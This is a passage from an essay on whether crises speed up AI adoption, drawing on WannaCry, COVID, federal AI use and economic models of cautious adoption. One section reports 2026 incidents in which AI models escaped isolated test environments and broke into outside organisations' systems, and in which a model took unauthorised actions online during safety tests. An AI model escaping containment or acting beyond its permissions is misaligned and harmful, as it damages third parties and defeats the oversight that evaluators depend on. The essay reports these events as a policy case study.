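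WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain reorganised how it handles such attacks, but much less changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan.

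COVID-19 was far worse than either, yet governments built few lasting institutions to handle the next global threat. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts, and the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement power.

From these cases they conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules if:

- the problem is undeniable;
- it harms all the major powers about equally;
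- it falls in a field where people trust technical experts;
- institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

Three cases are too few to establish this, and they can't test the conditions they were used to suggest. The requirement of equal harm looks especially hard to meet for AI, because a failure at an American company would give China a reason to criticise American AI and keep building its own. The practical advice that governments draft agreements before they need them is sounder than the theory. The United States did this with limits on a group of refrigerant gases, years before other countries accepted them in 2016.

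Rules made after a crisis would not necessarily reduce the use of AI. The reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis kept banks in business. A hospital that had refused to buy an AI system might change its mind if the system were certified as safe, because the certificate would make the purchase seem less risky and save the hospital months of testing.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

A small real-world test of this question came in 2026, when AI models broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had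 told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others.

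The companies first responded by investigating. Anthropic urged other developers to check their own tests. It also signed an agreement with METR, the evaluator whose report had led forecasters to change their dates, for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

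Governments moved more slowly. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Union's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they volunteered insufficient. The office had gained its enforcement powers only in August. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By December 6 the European Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

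The European requests are about the break-ins, so the two are directly linked. The break-ins have a much weaker link to the voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed with the White House in the autumn, because a researcher's widely read resignation came in the same weeks and officials may already have been preparing the commitments.

Whether users reacted is unknown, because the Real-Time Population Survey's latest figures date from May, before any of the disclosures. American officials who spoke publicly in October mostly described expanding their use of AI. That fits the adoption rule, since a failed test at a laboratory does not make a chatbot less useful to office workers and gives them little reason to fear it.

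The break-ins met few of Chatham House's conditions. They did little visible damage and did not harm the major powers equally. But cybersecurity does have trusted experts, and almost all the responses came from existing bodies, as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect. The break-ins clearly met the warning-shot condition of attribution, because the companies themselves said that their models had carried them out, but there was no victim whom the public could picture.

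### How would people react to something worse?

We can learn little from incidents this mild about a disaster that kills people. Researchers could learn more by describing imaginary disasters to survey respondents, but such experiments seem to be rare. The nearest recent example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people to choose between pairs of proposed AI rules. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. The study measured which rules people prefer, but not how a disaster would change those preferences.

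The same method would work for disasters. Researchers could tell some respondents that a pandemic was natural and others that AI had helped to create it, and tell half of each group that AI was also helping doctors to find a treatment. They would then ask everyone whether hospitals should use more AI. If the news about treatment cancelled out the blame, that would support the prediction that pandemics bring more AI. A survey with 500 people in each of the four groups would usually detect differences between groups of about nine percentage points. However, people answering a questionnaire are not frightened, and frightened people may behave differently.

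Conditional forecasts would also help. The LEAP panel's median forecast for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 is a single figure for all possible futures. The same experts could forecast the share of hours if an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off power to a large city in 2027, and the share if a natural pandemic began that year instead. The gap between the two forecasts would be an estimate of how much the cause of a calamity affects AI use.

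### A government in a hurry

Governments would have to manage most calamities, and they may be badly placed to adopt AI in the middle of one. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by the research group Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI. The worry is that agencies will move slowly until a crisis or a sudden change of priorities, and then adopt powerful systems all at once.

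Late adoption would be riskier because agencies would have less time to test systems and fewer staff who understood them. The systems would also be more capable, so their mistakes could do more harm. If only a few companies were still competing by then, the government would have less bargaining power as a customer. Forethought recommends steady adoption now and "emergency teams" of AI experts who could join the government at short notice.

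Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 federal agencies in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions explain some of the growth. Five large agencies account for over half the total. Among the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60 percent are still trials or not yet in operation.

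The safeguards are less advanced. Agencies classed 445 of these uses as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the main basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. Agencies are supposed to report how they tested these systems, how they monitor them and how people can appeal. Some of this information is missing for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in operation. Agencies may have run tests they didn't report, but if they can't document their checks in an ordinary year, they are unlikely to do so in an emergency.

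A staff shortage can have much the same effect as a calamity. At a conference in October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop for AI tasks, because cuts had left his agency without the people to do it. He would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the customs agency, disagreed and wanted people to stay involved (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Under the adoption rule, losing staff raises the benefit of AI even when nothing else has happened, but it also removes the people who would have checked the results.

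Critics of Forethought's argument think adopting AI could make governments worse at regulating it. An agency that depends on a product will hesitate to restrict it, and government contracts would give AI companies more money to develop faster. Some add that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the skill. Supporters reply that regulators need both, and that governments buy much less AI than private businesses do.

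Another objection is that outside emergency teams would still have to go through the approvals, purchasing rules and training that cause much of the delay in government. This seems right as long as the rules stay in force. In a crisis, a government may suspend purchasing rules within days, but staff would still have to learn the new systems, so preparation would help most with training.

Critics also point out that Forethought offers little evidence that gradual adoption is safer. The emergencies so far provide some, since people often adopted AI faster than they checked it. But there was no slower adoption to compare these cases with, so the argument still rests heavily on theory.

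### Why a careful planner would go slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will cause a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector using the new technology, and some of those sectors could not switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the more confident everyone becomes that no disaster is coming.

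A planner who cares about the whole of society should switch a sector when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss. With the values in their numerical example, the condition is:

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their yearly growth rates. *μ* is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the chance per year that it arrives if one is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. The bracket is a trapped sector's total loss, which is the old output it could have gone back to plus the damage beyond what the new technology still produces.

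In the example, the initial belief in a disaster is 20 percent, the average wait for one is 20 years, and half of the sectors could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. With these numbers, the formula gives the following path.

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
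|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should be very slow at first and then speed up. More surprisingly, a better technology should eventually spread more slowly. Its damage grows with its abilities, and because its benefits lie mostly in the distant future, a delay of some years sacrifices little by comparison. Private firms would move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors for a time.

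The figures of 40 to 60 years are only illustrative, because nobody knows how likely a disaster is or how much damage it would do. The model also works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example, so it cannot describe the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

The most important assumption is that people learn about the danger just by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that the advice generally reverses if they learn by using the technology. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse it. The break-ins suggest that both kinds of learning matter. Nobody would have discovered them without running the models, but Anthropic found its first three only when it reviewed old transcripts.

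*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who does not know what a company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. In the model, the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But the model assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which governments find hard to do in an emergency.

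None of these models includes an outside calamity, but the formula from Acemoglu and Lensman suggests how to treat one. If the new technology suddenly becomes much more valuable, as in a pandemic, the left side grows and even a cautious planner should adopt sooner. The danger is that *η* stays high, so the sector is still locked in after the emergency. If sectors could always switch back, *η* would be zero, the right side would disappear, and the planner could adopt whenever the new technology was better. Preserving the ability to switch back means keeping the old system running, training some staff to work without AI, and giving emergency permissions an end date. A health authority that dismissed its nurses after buying the call-sorting software would lose most of that ability.

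### An emergency or a transformation?

Even remarkably fast adoption in one field would not transform the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution. Suppose that a pandemic led American health care workers to use AI in half their working hours within a year. Health care provides roughly a tenth of the country's jobs. If it started at the national average of 6.3 percent, the share of all work hours that AI assists would rise to about 10.7 percent. If the additional hours saved as much time as AI-assisted hours do now, the total saving would rise from 2.2 to about 3.7 percent of working time.

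AI use that begins in an emergency could still spread to other tasks. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model for an emergency can also use it for billing, staff rotas and letters, whereas an X-ray model can only read X-rays. Staff who have practised with AI use it for more of their tasks. Adoption can also continue after a crisis, as it did when shops kept joining India's digital wallet after the cash returned. If officials suspend rules to allow one use of AI, the rules may also stay suspended for other uses.

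How far AI use would spread in a crisis depends on a long-disputed question about diffusion, whether advanced AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. If it can, as the fast side in Sarma and colleagues' review expects, a crisis that removed the legal obstacles would leave few others. Otherwise, organisations would still take years to reorganise, whatever the law allowed. The emergencies so far favour the slow side, since AI use in each stayed close to the problem that prompted it. But most of them began before AI could reliably do weeks of guided work.

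A major war is the calamity most likely to transform an economy, because it would be long, hit many sectors at once and involve an opponent. Firms would have time to reorganise, and governments would have the money and authority to make them do it. But a war in Taiwan could also destroy the factories that make most of the world's most advanced chips, leaving every country with far too few computers to run the AI it wanted.
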